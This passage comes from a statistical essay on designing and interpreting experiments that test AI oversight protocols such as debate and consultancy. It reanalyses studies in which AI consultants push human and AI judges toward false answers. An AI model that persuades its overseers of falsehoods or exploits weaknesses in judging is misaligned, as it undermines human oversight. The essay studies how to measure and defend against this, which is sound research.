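| 320 | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Unlimited | 89% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With 20 claims, no number of judges can raise power to 80%. A plan with 40 judges and 80 claims has far more power than one with 160 judges and 20 claims, although both produce 3,200 verdicts. These power calculations use the normal distribution, which slightly overstates power in small experiments.

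The usual mistake is to calculate one difference per judge, averaged over the claims, and test whether those differences are reliably above zero. This leaves out σ_b²/*n*. Suppose two protocols are equally sound over the whole population of false claims. With 40 judges and 20 claims, this test would report a significant difference about 26% of the time instead of 5%. With 160 judges, the rate would rise to about 51%, because the extra judges measure the peculiarities of those 20 claims more precisely. The test is valid only for conclusions about those 20 claims.

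Experimenters often recruit many participants but give them too few items to judge. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on how well people detect lies, in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge.

In radiology, where these experiments are called multi-reader multi-case studies, readers are usually scarcer than cases. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, used data from five radiologists and 114 patients to plan a comparison of two ways of displaying MRI scans to detect a tear in the aorta. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a radiologist rates a random patient with the condition as more suspicious than a random patient without it. To detect a difference of 0.05 with 80% power, a study needs 170 patients with six radiologists and 213 with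 five. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients are not enough.

If the researchers want to draw conclusions only about the radiologists in the study, a study with five radiologists needs 126 patients instead of 213. Hillis and Schartz recommend this narrower conclusion when a study has fewer than four readers, and they ask researchers to state which population their result covers. The same advice suits an experiment with three AI judges, which can give a precise answer about those three models but provides little evidence about AI judges in general.

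### Several questions from one source

Many task sets contain groups of related questions, such as ten questions about one story or ten versions of one mathematics problem. Reusing a story or problem saves the work of finding or writing a new one, but ten related questions usually provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision is lost when problems share templates. The test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling in templates with different details. A small language model attempted 100 problems at a time. Across repeated draws, the standard deviation of its score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each.

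The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74. With that correlation, doubling the test from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%. The experimenter would do better to look for more templates.

Some sources are less uniform. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, in which AI systems fix faults in 12 software projects, and found a typical correlation within projects of only 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks, 20 from each of two projects, gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole set.

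The best number of questions per source is √[*k*(1 − ρ)/ρ], where adding a source takes as many resources as adding *k* questions and ρ is the correlation. This is the earlier formula for trials per task, with sources in place of tasks and questions in place of trials. If *k* is 10, the best number is about 2 when the correlation is 0.74 and about 16 when it is 0.037.

An experimenter can estimate the correlation in a pilot. Qiu recommends using several problems from each of at least 15 sources. The predicted increase in the standard deviation was usually between 11% below and 16% above the measured increase with 15 sources, and between 38% below and 20% above it with six. The pilot on 15 questions took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for one 100-problem test, so it is worthwhile only if the experimenter will use the estimate many times. Earlier results on the same tasks can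 replace the pilot. On SWE-bench, the public results of three other systems predicted the effect for a typical new system about as well as the results of ten.

A pilot is particularly useful when the main experiment has few sources. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Resampling whole templates, a common correction, raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show reliably how much templates vary. Widening the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, calculated from the pilot's correlation, raised it to 93%.

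Qiu found two ways such calculations can mislead. First, the simple design effect predicted that moving from 100 templates to ten would multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, but the measured figure was 3.5. Most of the gap arose because the 100-template tests used a large share of the available templates, which made their scores unusually stable. A formula that allowed for this also gave 3.5. Second, a high correlation within groups need not come from shared sources. On MATH-500, grouping problems by subject and difficulty gave a correlation of 0.40, but the extra variation disappeared once every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels. The experimenter therefore needs to fix that mix before estimating how much the sources matter.

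These correlations describe a single system's score. An experimenter comparing two protocols needs the correlation of the differences between their scores, which may be much lower than 0.74. The experimenter can estimate it by running both protocols on several questions per source.

### The same tasks over many rounds of development

Developers usually test a protocol more than once, reading the judge's mistakes and changing the instructions before they run the same tasks again. Reusing the tasks speeds up development because a change in the score is not due to a change of tasks. But the score gradually stops being a fair estimate of performance on new tasks, because developers keep the changes that happened to work on the old ones.

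Using scores on the same tasks to build a protocol can inflate its measured accuracy more than picking the best of several finished protocols. Suppose a judge cannot tell true claims from false ones, and its verdicts are arbitrary but repeatable under any given instructions. A developer tries 50 sets of instructions on the same 200 claims, half of them true. The best set will be right about 58% of the time by luck. If the developer then reverses the verdicts from every set that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote over all 50, the vote will be right about 65% of the time on those 200 claims but 50% of the time on new ones. Few developers would do this deliberately, but repeatedly revising a prompt in response to its score can have a similar, milder effect.

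The standard remedy is a held-out set. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends refining prompts on a development set and then testing the final prompt on separate data. The held-out set must be large enough for the planned comparison on its own, because the development tasks don't count toward the sample size. For example, a comparison that needs 469 false claims needs 469 that were not used in development.

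The pilot and held-out data also need to come from different sources. In GSM-Symbolic, an easy template and a hard one may come from the same original question. When Qiu first split the templates at random within each difficulty level, at least 28 of the roughly 35 original questions in the pilot were also in the held-out data. If a developer tunes a debate prompt on five questions about a story, the other five questions about that story are not a fair test.

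A held-out set protects against tuning only until the developers act on its result. If they revise the protocol because of a poor score and test it again on the same set, that set has become a second development set. The simplest solution is to keep several held-out sets and use each one once.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a more economical solution in 2015, called the reusable holdout. The developers never see the held-out results directly. They submit each new version to a program, which works as follows:

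1. It calculates the error rate on both the development set and the held-out set.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a tolerance, it returns only the development figure. The developers learn that they have not badly overfitted, and almost nothing else about the held-out tasks.
3. If the rates differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed allowance. The tolerance is slightly random too, so that the developers cannot work out the exact rate from many small changes.
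4. When the allowance runs out, the developers need a new held-out set.

The method allows many tests as long as few of them reveal overfitting, but it needs large sets. With 469 false claims in each set and a soundness error of 20%, the difference between the development and held-out error rates has a standard error of 2.6 points. The tolerance would have to be about 5 points to avoid frequent false alarms, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points that existed only on the development set would usually go unnoticed. Fresh held-out sets are the better choice for most verification experiments, which have hundreds of claims rather than many thousands.

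Tasks can also leak into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. This can happen by accident, since a model trained on web pages can absorb any published test. Suppose the judge has memorised the answers to 20% of the tasks and rejects false claims on those tasks under either protocol. True soundness errors of 30% and 15% would then appear as 24% and 12%. Both protocols would look sounder than they are, and the difference between them would shrink from 15 points to 12. If the debaters have memorised the answers instead, they may argue with more knowledge than they would on a new question. Tasks written after the models' training data were collected avoid both problems, as do tasks that are never made public.

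NIST launched a programme of this second kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to the programme's overview (NIST (2026)), outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with results from one model and three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. None concerns a verification protocol. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that results on so few datasets should not be expected to carry over to new ones, which is again the problem of too few sources.

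Testing a model on private questions usually requires the evaluator to trust the developer with the questions, or the developer to trust the evaluator with the model's weights. Google DeepMind (2026) describes "double-blind" evaluations that use secure hardware to hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. An outside group could use the same arrangement to test AI judges on a collection of false claims while keeping the collection private.

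Keeping the tasks secret prevents contamination, but developers who can submit new versions repeatedly and see each score can still tune to the hidden tasks by keeping the changes that suit them. An evaluator can reduce this risk by limiting the number of submissions, rounding the scores or replacing some of the tasks from time to time.

### Choosing between crossed, nested and partly crossed designs

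In a crossed design, every judge sees every task. In a nested design, each judge has tasks that nobody else sees. In a partly crossed design, judges and tasks are divided into blocks, and all the judges in a block see the same tasks.

The choice is easy with AI judges because they do not remember earlier trials if the experimenter starts each one afresh. Every judge can therefore evaluate every task under every protocol. The number of different judges still limits precision. With five models and the variances used above, the σ_J²/*J* term alone gives a standard error of 4.5 points for a conclusion about AI judges in general, however many tasks there are.

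With human judges, the choice depends mainly on whether tasks or people's time is scarcer. Suppose 40 people can judge 20 false claims each, which gives 800 verdicts in every design. Using the same variances, and supposing also that claims differ in general difficulty by about 20 points, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | False claims needed | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed: all 40 judges see the same 20 claims | 20 | 5.5 |
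| Partly crossed: four blocks of ten judges | 80 | 3.9 |
| Partly crossed: 20 pairs of judges | 400 | 3.3 |
| Nested: each judge has 20 different claims | 800 | 3.5 |

In the first three designs, half the judges in each block see a given claim under protocol A and half under B. Moving from one block to four cuts the standard error by nearly a third without adding to anyone's workload, so the fully crossed design makes sense only when additional claims are very hard to get.

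Judd and colleagues point out that a nested design is always more powerful than a crossed one with the same number of responses per person, provided the tasks relate to the conditions in the same way. That proviso fails here because a claim with only one judge can appear under only one protocol, unless that judge sees it twice, so its general difficulty no longer cancels out of the comparison between protocols. Assigning each claim to two judges, one under each protocol, avoids this problem and requires half as many claims.

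Nesting is also simple to organise, and averaging the results by judge gives a valid test without a special model. Clark made this point about averaging, and R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* confirms it. Nesting also suits experiments where claims are easy to obtain but each takes a long time to judge. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, which tested software for detecting prostate cancer, 16 radiologists split 480 cases, 30 each. They read every case twice, with and without the software, four weeks apart. Repeating the cases cancelled out differences in difficulty, but it relied on the radiologists forgetting the cases between readings.

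Whatever the design, each judge should normally use all the protocols, because differences in leniency between judges then cancel. This doesn't work well if using one protocol changes how a judge behaves under another, for example because the judges need long training or would guess the purpose of the experiment. Giving each judge only one protocol avoids that problem but requires many more judges. In Hillis and Schartz's example, the study needs eight radiologists and 134 patients if each radiologist uses both displays. If each uses only one, it needs 20 radiologists and about the same number of patients.

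## Experiments with human judges

The first experiments on debate with human judges found no benefit. Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two of them in 2022 on QuALITY, a set of hard questions about long texts. People wrote short arguments for competing answers, and judges with limited access to the text chose an answer. They reported the results in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*.

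A non-significant result alone doesn't support the claim in either title. If judges are right about 60% of the time, ruling out a 5-point gain takes roughly 740 independent verdicts per condition, even if both conditions score exactly the same. With 100 verdicts per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is ±14 points.

A later experiment with one-turn debates found no clear benefit, but it could not rule out a worthwhile gain of 10 percentage points. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-choice questions each and let them question GPT-3.5 before answering. Half of them also saw an argument for each answer. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, which the researchers took as a failure to find a benefit. But with about 384 answers per group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +10 points, and it would be wider if it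 allowed for several answers coming from the same person.

### What hiding the text does

Julian Michael and colleagues changed the design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) by letting only the debaters read the text. Debate now beat consultancy when the debaters were people, but Khan and colleagues point out that there was no such benefit with AI debaters.

Hiding the text from the judge leaves plenty of room for debate to improve accuracy, but some of the improvement comes from the quotations. When Khan and colleagues showed an AI judge only the debaters' quotations, it was more accurate than with quotations and arguments together, and it was less accurate with arguments alone. Consultancy is therefore a fairer comparison for debate than the judge answering alone, because a consultant can also quote the text, although only for one side.

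Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges, trained them over several weeks and kept 21. They chose the 21 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, without using the answer key. Each judge received 47 questions, each about a different story, and the researchers randomised answer positions and assignments. The experiment produced 953 verdicts.

Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question. Debate's advantage over consultancy was significant both when judges just read a transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to accuracy in debates.

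The number of stories limits the precision of this result more than the number of verdicts does. Suppose that debate's advantage typically varies by 20 points between questions and by 10 points between judges, as in the earlier examples. With 47 questions and 21 judges, this variation alone gives a standard error of 3.6 points, so the interval around the 10-point difference would be at least ±7 points for a conclusion about such questions and judges in general. The experiment is good evidence that debate helps trained, careful judges when the debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see.

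Khan and colleagues also tested AI judges, which were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% alone. These figures come from only 47 questions, so each has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, but all three models that served as judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy on a set of 400 questions.

Judges also became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The researchers measured persuasiveness and accuracy on separate sets of questions, which avoids the selection bias described earlier. However, the replicate for this claim is the debater, and the 20 debaters were variants of only four language models. Because the underlying model was the best predictor of persuasiveness, the 20 debaters provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated ones would.

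### Claims that people already have views about

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have strong opinions, unlike a science-fiction story they haven't read. From 650 people surveyed in the United States, they selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges evaluated 121 claims. In each session they gave a verdict, went through three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o, and gave a second verdict.

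Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Across 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was 10 percentage points higher in debates, with an interval from about 4 to 16 if all sessions are treated as independent. Each judge contributed several sessions, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

The larger problem is how judges were assigned to protocols. All 68 did consultancy first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for debate, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more engaged as a group and had already practised on consultancies. Accuracy before the sessions was similar under both protocols, which suggests that the 51 didn't know much more about the subject, but they may have been better at using arguments. Comparing these judges' debates with their own consultancies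 would remove the effect of selection, but removing the effect of practice would have required counterbalancing the order of the protocols.

Rahman and colleagues also report that debate's advantage was greatest for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points (p < 0.01), compared with 4.7 points for sceptics (p = 0.2). Their direct test of whether the advantage differed between the groups gives p = 0.13, so it is not clear that belief made any difference. (GPT-4o also judged the debates in the guise of the human participants and was right 78.5% of the time, but many personas of one model are not many independent judges.)

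Consultancy's small average change hides two large ones. The published counts allow a calculation of both error rates:

| Consultant's side | Sessions | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer: judge accepts it | 230 | 39% | 63% |
| True answer: judge rejects it | 218 | 38% | 16% |

The consultant moved judges more than 20 points towards its side, whether that side was right or wrong. Consultancy had a soundness error of 63% and a completeness error of 16% in this experiment. The shifts towards right and wrong answers cancel only because the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

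### When the consultant is usually right

Recchia and colleagues argue that assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time changes what the comparison measures. A judge who always defers to such a consultant is right only 50% of the time. In ordinary use, AI systems are right more often than that and people know it, so deferring to them is tempting and fairly accurate.

The error rates above show how much this matters. If a consultant is right in a share *r* of cases, and judges accept 84% of its true answers and 37% of the time reject its false ones, then their accuracy is

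0.84*r* + 0.37(1 − *r*).

With a consultant that is right half the time (*r* = 50%), judges' estimated accuracy is about 61%. It matches debate's 70% when *r* is about 70%, and rises to 79% when *r* is 90%. The calculation is rough, because a consultant that chose its own side would be wrong mainly on hard claims, and judges who knew its record would trust it more. But it shows that debate's lead in Rahman and colleagues' experiment could disappear with a consultant that is usually right.

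Assigning the consultant a side at random gives the experimenter plenty of false answers, which are needed to measure soundness. Letting the consultant choose its side, known as open consultancy, lets the experimenter test whether a protocol improves on trusting the AI system. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy by a frontier model.

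One study's main experiment tested a simpler aid than debate. In it, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right for 36 of the 48 questions, and then spent about 20 minutes per question on online research. A random half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to investigate. In simulations, this design had 90% power to detect an improvement of four correct answers per person, or about 8 percentage points.

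People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74% (p = 0.19). The interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +1 percentage points, which rules out a useful gain on these 48 questions. The null result from the 192-person experiment did not rule one out. This result is weaker evidence about other questions, and much weaker evidence about soundness because only 12 of GPT-4's answers were false.

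Both groups scored about 75%, the score someone would have got by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Several participants said they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and took that as support for its answers.

Recchia and colleagues measured how much each person's log-odds on the right answer improved, and the group with suggestions improved by 0.17 less (p = 0.09). Their mixed model estimated almost the same shortfall, 0.16, but with p = 0.010, because its standard error was 0.06 and the simple comparison of participants gives about 0.09. The model allowed participants to differ in their overall level but not in how much they improved, so it overstated the information in repeated answers from one person.

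Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model and people on their own. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong, and people who exchanged none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which would produce better results than either alone without any real checking. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish it, because hard questions also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes.

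### One debate per judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used 507 judges, by far the most of any of these experiments, and each took part in only one debate or consultancy. This rules out carry-over, but they produced fewer comparisons of protocols than Khan and colleagues' 21 judges.

The experiment used a 5 × 2 between-subjects factorial design that crossed five protocols with whether judges began with a true or a false general belief about the topic. The topics were ten scientific developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes, with ten specific questions about each. Claude Opus 4.5 argued every side. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. In one version of debate, the second choice concerned a different question on the same topic. Two other protocols added a group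 discussion after the debate, one with other people and one with two AI models.

The researchers recruited about 690 people online and excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. They also sometimes removed people at random to balance the two belief groups. They say they assigned participants to questions at random, but don't say the same about protocols. Average pay ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour depending on the protocol, which suggests that the protocols ran as separate studies. If so, differences in results between protocols may partly reflect who signed up for each one.

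Judges in both discussion protocols gave a verdict straight after the debate, before any discussion, so the experiment contains three groups that did the same thing:

| Group | Judges | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 | 16 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 | 19 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 | 21 |
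| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 | 18 |

The headline result, in the second row, is a gain of 16.3 points (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), the largest of the three. Combining all 324 judges gives a gain of 10.2 points, with an interval from 5 to 16.

### A significant gain in one group only

The researchers conclude from the first two rows that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. Each conclusion is based on comparing people's accuracy with their own earlier accuracy, so neither comparison tests whether debate is better than consultancy.

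Suppose both protocols really raised accuracy by 8 points. With as many judges and as much switching as in this experiment, debate's gain would be significant about 34% of the time and consultancy's about 20% of the time. In about 27% of such experiments, only debate's gain would be significant, even though the protocols were equally good.

The AI-judge results in the same paper illustrate the problem. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by 7.8 points after consultancy (p = 0.041) and by 6.3 points after debate (p = 0.068). The declines differ by 1.5 points, but anyone who compared the p-values would conclude that only consultancy does harm. The researchers tested the protocols against each other and rightly reported no difference.

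For human judges, they print a direct test only between the two versions of debate. The counts in their appendix are enough to compare debate with consultancy:

| Debate minus consultancy | Difference (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | +8.9 | −6.0 to +23.8 | 0.24 |
| Final accuracy, allowing for each judge's first answer | +12.2 | −1.5 to +25.8 | 0.08 |
| Change in accuracy | +18.8 | +1.6 to +36.0 | 0.03 |
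| Final accuracy, all three debate groups | +9.9 | −2.3 to +22.1 | 0.11 |
| Change in accuracy, all three debate groups | +12.7 | −2.6 to +28.0 | 0.10 |

Only one of the five comparisons is significant, even before correcting for multiple tests, and it is the one most favourable to debate. The main debate group started 10 points below the consultancy group, before anyone had read an argument. A group that starts with unlucky guesses will tend to score closer to 50% on a second try, even if the arguments have no effect. The second row accounts for this by comparing judges who started with the same answer. Overall, the data favour debate by roughly 10 points but are compatible with no advantage. Adding debate judges would barely reduce the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the 80 people in the consultancy group.

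Judges' changes of answer are more informative than the averages. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, 35% changed to the right one after the main debate and 41% after consultancy. Among those who started with the right answer, 11% abandoned it after debate and 44% after consultancy. This last difference is too large to attribute to chance, although nobody specified the comparison in advance. It suggests, despite the paper's title, that debate's advantage over consultancy comes more from keeping judges from abandoning right answers than from helping them correct wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues also found that judges abandoned right answers much less often after debate, while the rates of correcting wrong answers did not differ significantly. An obvious explanation is that a debate always includes someone defending the right answer, and a consultancy often doesn't.

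### What the sample size and the ten topics allow

The researchers calculated that they needed 200 participants, 20 in each of the ten combinations of protocol and belief, for 80% power to detect an interaction of "medium" size (*f* = 0.25). In a comparison of two protocols, an effect of that size is half a standard deviation, or about 25 percentage points when judges are right about half the time. Khan and colleagues found an advantage of only 10 points for debate over consultancy. With the 92 and 80 judges actually used in the two protocols, the minimum detectable difference in final accuracy is about 21 points. Detecting a true difference of 9 points would take about 480 judges per protocol.

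The comparison between the two versions of debate has the same weakness. Judges were right 57.6% of the time on the question they had read about and 58.4% on a related one. The interval for the first figure minus the second runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points. The researchers take the similar accuracy as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the interval includes a 13-point drop on the related question, and judges in the ordinary version were only 7.6 points above chance, so the benefit could have vanished completely. Showing that accuracy on related questions is no more than 5 points lower would take about 1,500 judges per version.

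Adding judges would not solve the problem of having only ten topics. If debate's advantage had a standard deviation of 20 points across topics, having ten topics would contribute a standard error of 6.3 points, however many judges took part.

In all ten topics, the true general position is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress towards it, and the false position is that they have not or cannot. A judge who became more willing to believe in technological progress would do better on every topic, and on related questions too. Concrete evidence such as Concorde's commercial flights can easily cause that shift. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a general improvement in judgement from a greater willingness to believe in progress. Including topics on which the sceptical position is right would separate the two.

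Group voting weighted by confidence produced the paper's highest human accuracy, 65.3%. The researchers calculated this from existing responses by sorting 216 of the judges who had read debates into 72 groups of three, so the result is not independent confirmation that debate works. With 72 groups, the confidence interval extends about 11 percentage points in either direction.

### The same debates with AI judges

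AI models supplied more than 75,000 further verdicts on the same ten topics. They measure precisely how the models respond to these debates, but can't show how the models would do on other topics. For single judges, the researchers used tests that treat verdicts as independent, because the intraclass correlation within topics was at most 0.04. With about 20 verdicts per topic, even that correlation could multiply the variance of an estimated accuracy by 1 + 19 × 0.04 = 1.76.

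Most of the commercial models had little room to improve, because five of them started at 85% to 93% correct. Only GPT-5.2 gained significantly, by 5.6 points (p = 0.044). Gemini 3 Flash gained 3.0 points (p = 0.16), and the difference between those two gains could easily be due to chance.

To get model judges that were wrong half the time, the researchers instructed each model to hold either the true or the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy barely changed after debate, rising slightly when it started with the true belief and falling slightly when it started with the false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, nearly the same as the 324 people's rise from 48.5% to 58.6%. The title's contrast between humans and AI models is therefore too sweeping. An instructed belief is also a doubtful substitute for a real one, since a model that keeps it may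 only be following its instructions.

Three small open models were less accurate after debate, and much of the drop came from the order of the arguments. When Llama-3.1-8B was not instructed to hold a belief, it was right 74% of the time before the debate. Afterwards, it was right 83% of the time when the correct side argued first and 42% when that side argued second. An experimenter who used only one order would have concluded that debate either improves this judge's accuracy or seriously reduces it.

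## Experiments with AI judges across tasks and models

An AI judge can give thousands of verdicts at little cost and with no memory of earlier trials, but there are few independent models and subject areas to test. A claim such as "debate helps weaker models check stronger ones" is about models and subjects in general, so a thousand more verdicts from one model on one dataset add little support for it.

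There are hundreds of models to choose from, but they make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on a 71-model leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Six judges from two companies therefore probably provide much less evidence than six unrelated judges would, although models that share mistakes do not necessarily benefit equally from a protocol.

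In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether models that write in structurally different ways share fewer wrong answers. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model belongs to 37 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. They therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling models instead of pairs. They then averaged the results from ten benchmarks with equal weight and based the interval on how much those results varied. The average correlation was −0.22, with an interval from −0.31 to −0.12. An experimenter comparing protocols can choose replicates in the same way, by calculating the gain for each dataset or pair of models and treating those gains as the data.

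### Nine datasets and four judges

Most earlier work on debate had used a single reading-comprehension dataset. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether debate's benefit carries over to other kinds of task. Three of their nine datasets had a text that only the debaters could read, five had no hidden text and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued every side. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge questions with images.

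Debate beat consultancy on all nine datasets. If the two protocols were equally good and the datasets independent, the same protocol would win on all nine only 0.4% of the time. Two of the datasets use the same science questions, so eight is a fairer count, which raises the figure to 0.8%. However, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes consultancy a weak baseline.

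The comparison with a judge answering alone was mixed:

| Judge | Debaters have a hidden text | No hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

There was no clear difference on the image questions either (p = 0.11). Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges for tasks without a hidden text, because Gemma may be too weak to follow a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro is no weaker than the debaters. That is reasonable, but it leaves only two judges, and GPT-3.5's gain would not be statistically significant after correcting for the four judges tested.

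Their confidence intervals treat all questions of one type as independent, so they apply only to new questions from the same datasets. Intervals for new subject areas would have to be wider.

Summarising such a study by counting the datasets with a significant result can overstate the number of real effects because of false alarms, or understate it because small datasets miss real effects. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) proposes combining the p-values from all the datasets to estimate how many have a real effect. In one comparison on 23 test sets, this method gave evidence of an effect in 16, while simple counting gave 11.

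Kenton and colleagues' most relevant result for soundness came from experiments in which the AI chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to agree with the AI when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In open debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often than in open consultancy, which lowered the soundness error, and rejected right choices slightly more often, which raised the completeness error. Overall accuracy was about the same under both protocols on tasks without a hidden text, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement in soundness.

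### Scoring a protocol by what it rewards

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to judge accuracy as a measure for a different reason. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually pick the right answer on easy tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would score just as high there without any oversight.

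Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more an AI system gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because its judge always gives the answer the system argued for, so both probabilities are 1. The score doesn't depend on how often the system argues for the true answer when it can choose, which may change as models become more capable.

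In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version that stays finite when a probability is zero. Its formula simplifies to 2 × [*p*(true) − *p*(false)]. If the judge can only accept or reject, the average score is therefore 2 × (1 − the sum of the two error rates). This average is another single number that can hide a difference in soundness. Protocols A and B from the first section, with soundness errors of 30% and 15%, both score 1.30. The logarithmic version would score B higher (1.67 against 1.15) if the judge gave each protocol's acceptance rates as its probabilities on every answer.

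The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems and one judge, GPT-4o-mini. Three models played the debaters and consultants, and two of them did so both with and without a calculator. Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42 depending on the format, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone, 1.23 for a single argument with no questions, and only 0.28 to 0.37 for consultancy. Converted back into probabilities, these scores mean that the judge gave the right answer a probability of about 84% to 86% after a debate and 81% alone. A gap of 3 to 5 points on 100 questions could easily be due to chance, and an experiment with only one judge is weak evidence about judges in general. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as a demonstration and recommend more questions and models.

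Consultancy's score is too low to be due to chance, but the cause is uncertain. One proposed explanation is that asking the consultant questions makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had different instructions from the other agents. Under their prompt, their sole goal was to convince the judge, whether or not their arguments were correct. Giving every agent the same instructions could separate the two explanations.

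### When the AI systems may change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a protocol in which two AI systems cooperate. Each starts with its own answer. They look for the exact point where they disagree, and after each turn either may adopt the other's answer. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then answers the question.

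The researchers kept only questions on which exactly one of the two systems was right at the start, which left 620 from three sets of expert-level questions. Combining the three sets with two pairs of systems and two judges gave 12 conditions. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution, 49.2% with debate and 57.0% with double consultancy, in which the two systems argued separately. Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the 12 conditions.

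For a claim about AI systems in general, the replicate is the pair of systems, so this experiment has two replicates. The 12 conditions don't count as separate replicates, because both judges answered the same questions and the choice of judge hardly affected the result of disagreement resolution. The average gain over debate was 4.3 points for GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and 21.3 for GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2. An ordinary 95% interval based on these two gains extends more than 100 points either side of their mean, which covers nearly every possible result. The result is encouraging for GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2, but doesn't show how a third pair would do.

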